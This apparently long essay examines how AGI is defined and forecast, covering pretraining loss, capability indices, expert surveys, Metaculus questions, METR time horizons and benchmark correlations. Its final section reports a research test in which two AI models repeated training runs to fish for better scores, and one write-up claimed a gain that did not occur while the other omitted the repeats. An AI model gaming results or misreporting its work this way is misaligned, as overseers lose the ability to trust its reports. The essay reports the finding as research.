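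A single score also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra led the index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A model's score also depends on how testers award marks. KIberblick describes a benchmark on which the best coding agents passed almost two thirds of the individual tests but fully completed only 8 of 101 tasks.

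A capability index is therefore a practical version of the competence definition, and it has the same weakness, which is that someone has to choose the tasks. It can still help test the claim about loss because it measures what models can do after all their training.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection is that it misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures he used:

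| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because OpenAI trained it to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, from Kaplan's company, have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

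These comparisons use Anthropic's adaptation of Epoch AI's index. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, the adaptation covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether those benchmarks favor the kinds of problem that reasoning helps with most, so the exact size of the gaps is uncertain. Their direction is not in much doubt, because Epoch AI's public index also rose by 14 points per year after the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points per year for models without reasoning.

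GPT-4o and o1 are real counterparts to two of the test cases, the pretrained model and the same model after its developers have trained it to act as an agent. Loss cannot distinguish the two because developers measure it before post-training begins.

A forecaster who watched only loss would have been badly misled about OpenAI's progress, seeing almost none from 2023 to late 2025 and then a sudden leap in 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In that period reasoning models appeared, and the AGI score developed by Hendrycks and colleagues rose from 27% for GPT-4 to 57% for GPT-5. The post concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning,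 apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

### Can the predictive definition survive this?

According to KIberblick, Pachocki anticipated the objection by acknowledging that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its loss. But if post-training only harnesses an intelligence that is already there, GPT-4o had much the same intelligence as o1 but lacked a way to use it. On this view, GPT-4.5 scored below o3 because OpenAI had not trained it to reason in the same way, and it would have done better with the same post-training.

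That is plausible, and the study by Huang and colleagues supports it, because lower loss went with higher scores when post-training played no part. If it is true, a low loss would show how much ability developers could draw out of a model, but a forecaster would still have to predict when they will learn how to do so. For example, no one could have predicted when reasoning models would arrive from pretraining loss alone.

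Another defense is that pretraining loss measures prediction too narrowly. Suppose a text says that 8,633 is the product of 89 and another number, and the next token is "97". A pretrained model has to assign its probabilities at once, while a reasoning model could first divide 8,633 by 89 and then predict "97" with confidence. If a test gave models time to think before each prediction, o1 would probably do better than GPT-4o on such tokens, and the predictive definition would rank the two models correctly. Time to think would probably also help o1 predict what a program will print or whether a proof will pass a check. Kaplan's figures are therefore evidence against using pretraining loss as an indicator of AGI, but they do not refute the definition of intelligence as prediction.

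### How much progress happens at a fixed loss?

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measures, and not cross each one until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. The effect of such a limit depends on how much models can improve while their loss stays the same.

Vladimir Ivanov estimated this for openly available models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. For each he found the score on Epoch AI's index, the release date, and the loss of the pretrained model from which developers had made it. He then fitted a linear formula:

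predicted score = constant + b × loss + c × release date in years

The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. The value of c is 6.9, so a model should score 6.9 points higher than one with the same loss released a year earlier. The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore 52% as fast as progress overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. If the result also holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

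Loss clearly matters, since the estimate implies that about half of the yearly gain disappears when loss stays fixed. The other half continues, and measuring loss alone would miss it.

The true share could be larger, because Ivanov included only reasoning models and so left out the jump that came with the introduction of reasoning. Scores rose 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1 within seven months, more than twice his estimate for a year, although the comparison is rough because the two indices differ. Developers would also put more effort into post-training if they could no longer lower loss, which could speed up progress there. The true share could also be smaller, because the release date stands for everything that changed over those 18 months. Some newer models may have scored higher because their training data resembled the benchmarks.

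### Disputes about the measurements

OpenAI's figures may be flawed even as a measure of pretraining. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, which affects loss per token. Don't Worry About the Vase passes on a concern that the published figures may not correct for this.

Suppose a piece of code contains 1,000 tokens under the old tokenization method and 950 under the new one. A model that needs 910 nats for the whole text has a loss of 0.91 per token under the old method and 0.96 under the new one. A newer model would need 5% fewer nats for the same code to score 0.91 under the new method. If uncorrected, such a change could make progress in the years after GPT-4 look slower than it was. It would not explain the rapid fall in loss in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the method again so that the same code contained more tokens.

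According to the same blog, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of measurement. The blog expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI admits there is little test data. Critics have also questioned the use of code, because developers now train their models on more of it, so a model may improve at predicting code without improving as much at anything else.

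Ivanov tested whether the type of text mattered by measuring loss on web pages, code and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data. The three measures agreed closely, and his main result was much the same with each. This is some evidence against the objection, but he tested only open models, so it does not show that OpenAI's curve would have the same shape on ordinary prose.

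Losses from different companies are even harder to compare because each company uses its own code as the test text. Anthropic published its losses with Kaplan's reply, but as oaoage explains, readers can compare how fast the two curves fall, not their levels. Readers couldn't tell from a loss of 0.70 at Anthropic whether the company had reached Pachocki's range.

Loss is also easy to inflate. In Ivanov's example, a model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to every text containing it, so its loss is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Kaplan's more realistic worry is that a company could inflate its loss by adjusting the training or the format of the test, while barely reducing the model's abilities. Developers have little reason to do this when they only report loss, but if a high loss let them avoid a limit, they would have a strong one, and forecasters could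 no longer trust the figures either.

Kaplan adds that a limit on loss would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Alongside loss, he would track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The first is a measure of competence, and the last concerns one route to AGI. So neither company proposes to rely on prediction error alone.

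### Predicting the loss and predicting the abilities

Developers are good at forecasting loss. According to its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems. But the report says some abilities remained hard to predict. On one test of judgment, models had got worse as they grew larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

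The floor adds to the difficulty. Pachocki says that nobody knows how low loss can go, and that close to the floor small improvements would correspond to large leaps. The Direct Approach illustrates how much the floor matters, assuming OpenAI's figures are in nats. If the floor is 0.60, a fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 reduces the excess from 0.16 to 0.10, and the ideal judge needs 46 tokens instead of 29. If the floor is 0.67, the same fall reduces the excess from 0.09 to 0.03, and the judge needs 154 tokens instead of 51. We can't tell from the loss figures alone which floor is closer to the true one.

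Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to Pachocki's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This is a serious objection to the claim that falling loss has been a reliable predictor of new abilities, because Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the models existed. Any quantity that fell between 2022 and 2026 would correlate with the same advances, as would the date itself. The models also differed in their post-training and in how long they could reason, so the mathematical results of the model with a loss of 0.76 can't be attributed to its loss alone.

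Pachocki's forecast for losses between 0.68 and 0.70 is better evidence because he made it in advance. But he didn't specify an ability, and AI has changed so quickly in 2026 that almost any model with a loss in that range will be able to do something new. A forecast that a model will do a specific task, such as running a research project for a month without help, would be stronger evidence because it could turn out wrong.

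Kaplan compared models with similar losses and different post-training. To isolate the effect of loss, a developer could also give the same post-training to several pretrained models with different losses, then test them on tasks chosen beforehand. If new abilities kept appearing at the same loss, whatever the model's size and training data, forecasters would have good reason to treat that loss as a threshold.

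## How the choice of target changes the forecast date

Most AGI forecasts take their targets from competence definitions rather than from loss. The forecaster gives a date by which AI will match or surpass people at some range of work. Small changes in the description of that range can move the date by decades.

### Every task or every occupation

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences and journals. The survey took place in the fall of 2023 and described general human-level performance in two ways:

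- High-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- Full automation of labor exists when every occupation is fully automatable. An occupation qualifies "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers".

Both questions came with instructions to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think about "feasibility, not adoption". The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labor by 2116.

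These dates are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. Full automation of labor should therefore become feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence. Instead, respondents put it 69 years later, and earlier rounds of the survey had a similar gap:

| Survey | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
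|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The figure of 2138 comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), in which full automation of labor was 122 years away.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several explanations. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This difference can hardly explain the 69-year gap unless respondents thought such a disruption was likely.

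Respondents' other answers give little support to another possible explanation, that they thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Before they dated the automation of all labor, they had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77.

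Naming that occupation may itself have led respondents to give a later date. These respondents had also just estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They had particular obstacles in mind, whereas "every task" is abstract and makes it easy to forget the hardest cases.

Finally, some respondents may have estimated when AI would be adopted, even though the survey question explicitly excluded deployment. The mistake is easy to make. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, write that full automation of labor "requires not just capability but also economic deployment".

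### What the answer format adds

Half of the respondents received three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and chose a year for each. The other half received three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and chose a probability for each. The people who chose years gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, 17 years away, while those who chose probabilities gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2057, 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

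Grace and colleagues then fit a gamma curve to each person's three answers, and the choice of curve strongly affects distant dates. Suppose someone gives full automation of labor a 7% chance within 10 years, 13% within 20 and 30% within 50. A gamma curve fits these answers almost perfectly and reaches 50% after about 97 years, in 2120. But the respondent gave no opinion about any year after 2073, and another type of curve could fit the same answers about as well and reach 50% decades earlier or later.

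Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting the curves and combining them require judgment. Grace and colleagues take the mean probability for each year. If two researchers give a 60% chance by 2050 and a third gives 0%, the mean is 40%, so the combined forecast reaches 50% only after 2050. The median is 60%, which would put the date before 2050. Using the mean can thus let a skeptical minority make the published forecast considerably later.

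The survey also asked about 39 narrower tasks, and one of the answers conflicts with the date for high-level machine intelligence. Respondents gave AI even odds of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2050. But their date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, three years earlier.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists a further round of the survey in 2024. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median answer for the mathematical problem, from more than 1,000 researchers, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, 28 years before that date. Levent Alpöge has since used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of these problems. Surveys from before these results are now weak evidence of how far away AGI is,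 whichever wording one prefers.

### Metaculus's two questions

The forecasting site Metaculus replaces phrases such as "every task" with a list of tests. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a single system that can:

- reliably pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person, at the standard of a competition called the Loebner Silver Prize
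- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to
- match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

Matthew Barnett, who also worked on the Direct Approach, wrote the harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*. It requires a single system that can:

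- pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who ask difficult questions to expose the machine
- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, when connected to suitable robotic hardware
- average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS at the first attempt.

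Models passed some of these thresholds years ago. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics SAT, well above the 600 or so that put a student in the top quarter, and 87.5% on a large set of Winograd schemas. Later models averaged above 90% on MMLU. But the SAT condition also limits how many exams the training data can include, and the training data of a model trained on much of the internet probably includes more than ten. Such a model could fail the condition because of its training data even if it could prove new theorems.

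People disagree about which condition of the weak question is hardest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the Turing test, because that is the only condition in which someone actively tries to make the machine fail. In the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one bettor instead cited *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement that a single system meet all the conditions. A model that masters unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 might well master *Montezuma's Revenge* too, but somebody has to run the test within the time limit.

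Better language models help least with the strong question's robotics condition. The question can resolve through a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers that their system meets all the conditions, or a majority vote of Barnett and two AI experts. Brockman's remark about "the AGI era" does not qualify, because it does not refer to the conditions.

In October 2025, forecasters expected weak AGI in August 2027 and strong AGI in October 2033, according to Barnett's question page. Changing the target thus moved the date by about six years on the same site. The forecast for strong AGI has also moved without a change of target. Sarma and colleagues report that it was about 2070 in 2020. It was April 2030 in early 2025, then slipped to 2033, and had returned to April 2030 by December 2026.

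In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters also gave strong AGI a 25% chance of arriving by October 10, 2026. That date has passed with the question still open, which is consistent with their forecast because they gave a later date a 75% chance.

A jagged system cannot make up for failing one of the four tests by excelling at the others. But it could pass all four and still be very bad at something they don't cover, such as remembering last week's conversation. Sarma and colleagues argue that this narrowness probably makes Metaculus's dates earlier than those of surveys with broader targets. The robotics and training-data conditions push the dates later, because they exclude systems that many people would call AGI.

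### What OpenAI, Legg and Hassabis would accept

OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Scientific American, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't cover unpaid work or how the system acquired its skills.

The definition also does not specify how to measure "most". Suppose desk work accounts for 45% of working hours but 60% of wages. A system that outperformed people at all desk work but could do no physical work would be AGI if we count wages, but not if we count hours. A system with uneven abilities can meet the definition because it only has to outperform people at most work and can fail completely at the rest.

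The value of work also changes when AI can do it. If translation becomes almost free, it makes up a smaller part of the economy, and the work that only people can do makes up a larger part. An AI could then get better every year without reaching "most". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that avoided both problems. Its target was machines that could do more than 90% of the tasks in a US government database of occupations better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. This target is much more exact, though a rare task counts as much as one that occupies millions of people.

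Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. That may be a sensible view of the technology, but anyone forecasting when AGI will arrive has to treat its arrival as an event with a date.

Shane Legg defines "Minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people typically can. The definition excludes physical skill and exceptional achievements, so neither a robot that makes coffee nor a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would count toward it. According to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026), in November 2026 he provisionally estimated a 65% chance of reaching this target before 2028.

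A system with uneven abilities should fail Legg's standard for Minimal AGI, because strength in one area cannot make up for a missing ability in another. A model that could not form lasting memories, as Hendrycks and colleagues found of GPT-5, would lack an ability that almost everyone has. OpenAI's definition might still count that model as AGI. A forecaster could therefore expect AGI by OpenAI's definition to arrive before Minimal AGI, even though the word "minimal" suggests the opposite order.

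Demis Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that in October he expected AGI within two to three years, which means late 2028 or 2029. He has proposed testing whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

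This test demands a new theory rather than skill with existing ones. No current model can take it, because all of them were trained on text about general relativity. Somebody would have to train a new model only on texts from before 1911 and check that no later knowledge had slipped in. Far less text survives from that period than goes into a modern model, so a failure might be due to a lack of data. The test therefore partly measures how efficiently a system learns, as in Chollet's definition.

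Hassabis's test also doesn't match his definition. A system with uneven abilities could pass the test without meeting the definition, for example if it could derive general relativity but not plan a holiday. People alive in 1911 had general intelligence, though almost none of them could have derived the theory. Passing would be strong evidence of scientific creativity, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI as most people understand it.

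### METR's time horizon

None of these targets gives forecasters a number to follow from month to month, so many forecasters use METR's time horizon. METR gives AI agents software tasks and finds out how long skilled people take to do them. Agents usually succeed at short tasks and fail more often at long ones, so METR fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to task length. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success, where length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the agent spends working.

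One can write such a curve as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 5 hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time at tasks of 1 hour 15 minutes, but 99% of the time only at tasks of about 3 minutes. An employer who needs reliable work would find this agent much less useful than its five-hour horizon suggests.

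Sarma and colleagues report that METR's December 2025 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.5 gave a 50% horizon of nearly 5 hours. According to Todd, the best 80% horizon reached 3 hours in April 2026, which most forecasters had not expected until the end of the year. Todd had predicted 6 hours by then, and in October he thought this was on track.

To get a date for AGI from the horizon, a forecaster has to choose what task length would count as AGI. Suppose we require 80% success on tasks that take a person a month, or 160 working hours. The horizon would have to double 5.7 times from 3 hours to reach that length. It would do so in March 2028 if it doubles every four months, and in August 2029 if it doubles every seven. Requiring a year of work instead of a month adds 15 months at the faster rate and just over two years at the slower one. The threshold matters less here than in the survey because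 exponential growth, if it continues, covers a large gap quickly.

A more serious limitation is that METR's tasks all involve software, with clear goals and definite scoring. Most jobs also include vague instructions, colleagues who disagree, and results that nobody can check for months. All six models that Hong tested on everyday office work fell short of an employee's standard. METR's figures also become less certain as models improve, because an agent that succeeds at nearly all of the longest tasks leaves few failures for estimating the curve.

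*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of work. Experienced workers evaluated models' results on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's database. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take people an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they succeeded at more than 70%. If the trend continues, models will succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

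This looks slower than METR's results, but part of the difference may come from the measure. If success falls slowly as tasks get longer, with b at 0.5, a rise in success from 60% to 70% on these tasks more than doubles the 50% horizon, from 3.4 hours to 8.2. The targets also differ, since Mertens and colleagues count work of "minimally sufficient quality" and include only tasks that a language model could in principle do. Their projection for 2030 therefore does not imply that AI will outperform people at most economically valuable work by then.

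### Disagreement that definitions do not explain

Sarma and colleagues conclude that differences in definition explain some, but not all, of the disagreement about AGI. They distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it has large effects on society. One person might expect AGI by 2030 while another expects no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both could be right. Productivity across American manufacturing took two to four decades to rise after factories began to use electricity, though software can spread much faster.

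They also find that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, an Anthropic survey, provide an example of both effects:

| Expected by 2030 | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% of adults | 91% |
| AI can do at least 80% of the respondent's own work | 5% of workers | over half |

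In both groups, fewer people expect AI to do most of their own work than expect a great discovery, and that difference comes from the target. The groups also differ from each other on the same target, which may reflect what Anthropic's staff know about new models, the kind of work they do, or the optimism of people who chose to work there.

Experts also disagree when they answer identically worded questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. When asked how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and another quarter gave at most 30%.

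A forecast with an exact target can still be wrong. Todd predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. He did not know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and he assumed a rate between the old trend and the new one. Forecasters who agree on a definition of AGI still have to judge how fast AI will progress.

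### Moved thresholds and badly chosen ones

When AI passes a test and people still deny that it is AGI, others often accuse them of moving the goalposts. Sometimes the accusation is fair, but people can also have good reason to give up a test. Many once thought that playing chess well required general intelligence. Deep Blue showed that it does not, which was a good reason to drop chess as a criterion.

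Thresholds for AGI have also become easier to meet, which has brought AGI closer without any improvement in the machines. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines that could both read Shakespeare and grease a car. A later proposal, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, required a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. According to Melanie Mitchell in Scientific American, physical tasks were dropped from common definitions of AGI once it became clear that machines would keep struggling with them. AGI then came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later of what a person can do at a computer.

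To tell whether a forecaster moved a threshold or chose a bad one, we need to know what else they expected an AI that met it to be able to do. Suppose someone said in 2024 that an AI able to solve a Millennium Prize problem would also be able to run a research laboratory. If the AI that solves the problem can't run a laboratory, the forecaster was wrong about what solving it requires and should choose a better test. If it can, and the forecaster now asks for something else, they have moved the threshold. Few forecasters write down such expectations in advance, so we often can't tell afterward whether the threshold was moved or badly chosen.

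## The route to AGI that each definition suggests

People who define AGI differently often expect different routes to it. Those who equate intelligence with prediction tend to expect a single predictor to improve until it can do almost anything. Those who equate it with competence expect a broad system to lose its remaining weaknesses one by one. Many who emphasize learning expect specialized systems, or systems that specialize quickly, to cover the work together. No definition logically implies a route, because each route also depends on empirical claims, and recent results bear on several of them.

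### One predictor that improves at everything

The predictive route assumes that skills people regard as separate draw largely on the same knowledge and reasoning. If so, a model that gets better at predicting legal briefs should also get better at chemistry, even if nobody worked on its chemistry. The route also assumes that developers can keep lowering prediction error and that lower error makes the finished models more capable. Pachocki's forecast for the next range of losses relies on all three assumptions.

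The route would look doubtful if abilities improved only where developers had trained for them, or if they improved without better prediction. Kaplan's comparison of models with equal losses shows that abilities have already improved without better prediction to some extent.

### A broad system with a few gaps

On the competence route, AI already has most of the necessary abilities, and AGI arrives when the weakest domain reaches the threshold. GPT-5's weakest domain was memory storage, and progress in mathematics would not have made up for it. This applies only to definitions that, unlike OpenAI's, don't let strengths offset weaknesses.

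Two forecasters can agree on how likely each of a system's weaknesses is to disappear and still make very different forecasts of AGI, because they disagree about whether the weaknesses will disappear together. Suppose a system has ten weaknesses, and each has a 90% chance of disappearing by 2030. If they are independent, the chance that all ten disappear is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If a single underlying ability governs all ten, they disappear together, and the chance is 90%.

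This route would lose support if systems with a serious gap took over most work anyway because developers had found ways around the gap. It would also lose support if people discovered new weaknesses as fast as developers removed old ones, because the list of gaps would then be a poor guide to how far away AGI is.

### Many systems that cover the work together

Eric Drexler described a third route, Comprehensive AI Services, in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In his account, developers build AI systems to provide particular services, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Developing new services is itself a service that AI can increasingly provide. Once AI does this well, someone who needs a new skill can order a system that has it. Together, the systems could then do whatever a general agent could do, although no single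 system would need general ability or broad goals of its own.

Such a collection would be AGI under some definitions but not others. Metaculus's questions require a single system to pass every test. OpenAI's charter uses the plural "systems", so a large enough set of services might qualify if it were sufficiently autonomous.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, also expect specialized AI to outcompete general AI. They argue that a species suited to many environments is rarely the best in any of them, and that competition removes firms that fall short in their own market. AI models should face similar pressure, because users will avoid a model that is too costly or inaccurate for their purpose. The analogy is imperfect because a user can turn a general model into a passable specialist with a page of instructions, while an animal cannot change its body to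 suit each environment. A general model's training cost is also spread over all its uses.

This route works only if specialized systems are better or cheaper than a general one, and if work divides into parts with clear boundaries. The leading developers mostly sell general-purpose models, which so far is evidence against the first condition. The second condition fails for jobs such as running a company, where the difficulty lies in how the parts affect one another.

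New specialists must also be quick to make, and recent evidence on this is more encouraging. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou had models play the same board game ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially with practice. One game is a narrow test, but earlier models had barely benefited from practice.

### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

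These routes reflect an older dispute about whether there is one general ability to improve. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about it in 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to redesign itself could quickly go from modest ability to far surpassing people, possibly within a single project. He thought a few deep insights into how to think would matter most. His main evidence was that human brains differ little from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have been to the Moon.

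Hanson replied that most of what people can do comes from a vast stock of specific knowledge and tools that many people built up over a long time. Innovations tend to be small and to spread, so no single project would get far ahead. He later compared "intelligence" to "betterness". The word sums up everything good about a person, but nobody can work on betterness directly. They have to become kinder, fitter or more punctual. If intelligence is a summary of this kind, an AI cannot simply improve its intelligence and let the rest follow.

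Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the subject in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became the strongest Go program without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple, general method could quickly overtake knowledge that people had accumulated over centuries. Hanson answered that a simple method's success at one game showed little about how many tools a generally intelligent system would need.

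Language models partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. One training method produced a wide range of abilities, as Yudkowsky's argument would suggest. But the models get much of their ability from an enormous stock of human writing, and several companies have remained close in capability while spending huge sums, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

### Do benchmark scores share a common factor?

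If one ability drives all the others, models that do well on one benchmark should do well on the rest, and they generally do. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to scores on many benchmarks. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That sum accounted for about half of the variation, and its large weights were all positive, so it works as a measure of general capability.

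A second, much weaker component was high for models that were good at using computers and acting as agents but poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because a colleague of the analyst recognized the pattern as a description of Anthropic's Claude models.

The analysis offers two explanations for the main component, both of which would produce nearly the same table of scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all.

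For example, taller children in a school know more words, because height and vocabulary both increase with age. Among children of exactly the same age, the correlation nearly vanishes. AI models likewise get better at most things from one year to the next, and Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations for this reason. A fairer test would compare models released at about the same time.

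*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* did roughly that by dividing models into periods, and found that the common factor explained a smaller share of the variation after reasoning models arrived. However, it had complete scores for only eight models in the earlier period and four in the later one, so the drop could be due to chance.

According to Epoch AI's analysis, Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, where a model is good at many skills because its developer worked on each of them. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers also spend heavily on training tasks for particular industries, which would be wasteful if general improvements were enough. However, next-token prediction on ordinary web text once overtook specialized programs at many language tasks, which suggests that some training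 transfers broadly. There is probably enough transfer to make one model good at many things, but too little to remove every weakness without further work.

AI can still become general in a contingent world, but developers would have to pay for progress in each area, so a fall in investment would slow AI more than in a deep world. A forecaster who takes the competence route should also treat the remaining gaps as partly independent, which lowers the chance that all of them close by a given year.

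### Mathematics raced ahead

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. When its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and also solved the last problem that had defeated every earlier model.

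Progress on open-ended work was slower. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and those whose results are not. A computer can check a proof or a numerical answer in seconds, so developers can reward a model for millions of correct ones, but nobody can check a research plan that way.

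*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's demanding test of open-ended research. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent technique that human researchers had published and the models had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

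Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but its method made training much slower. With equal training time, it achieved 15%, and even that seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, contrary to the claim in its write-up. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up did not mention them.

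This was only one research problem, and the standard was high. Published techniques are the successes among many more ideas, so many human researchers would also have failed to match this one in a single attempt. The misleading write-ups are a more serious weakness, because they mean someone has to check all the work. The training data for two newer models probably included descriptions of the human technique, but the models still did not fully match it, so having the right idea was not the only difficulty.

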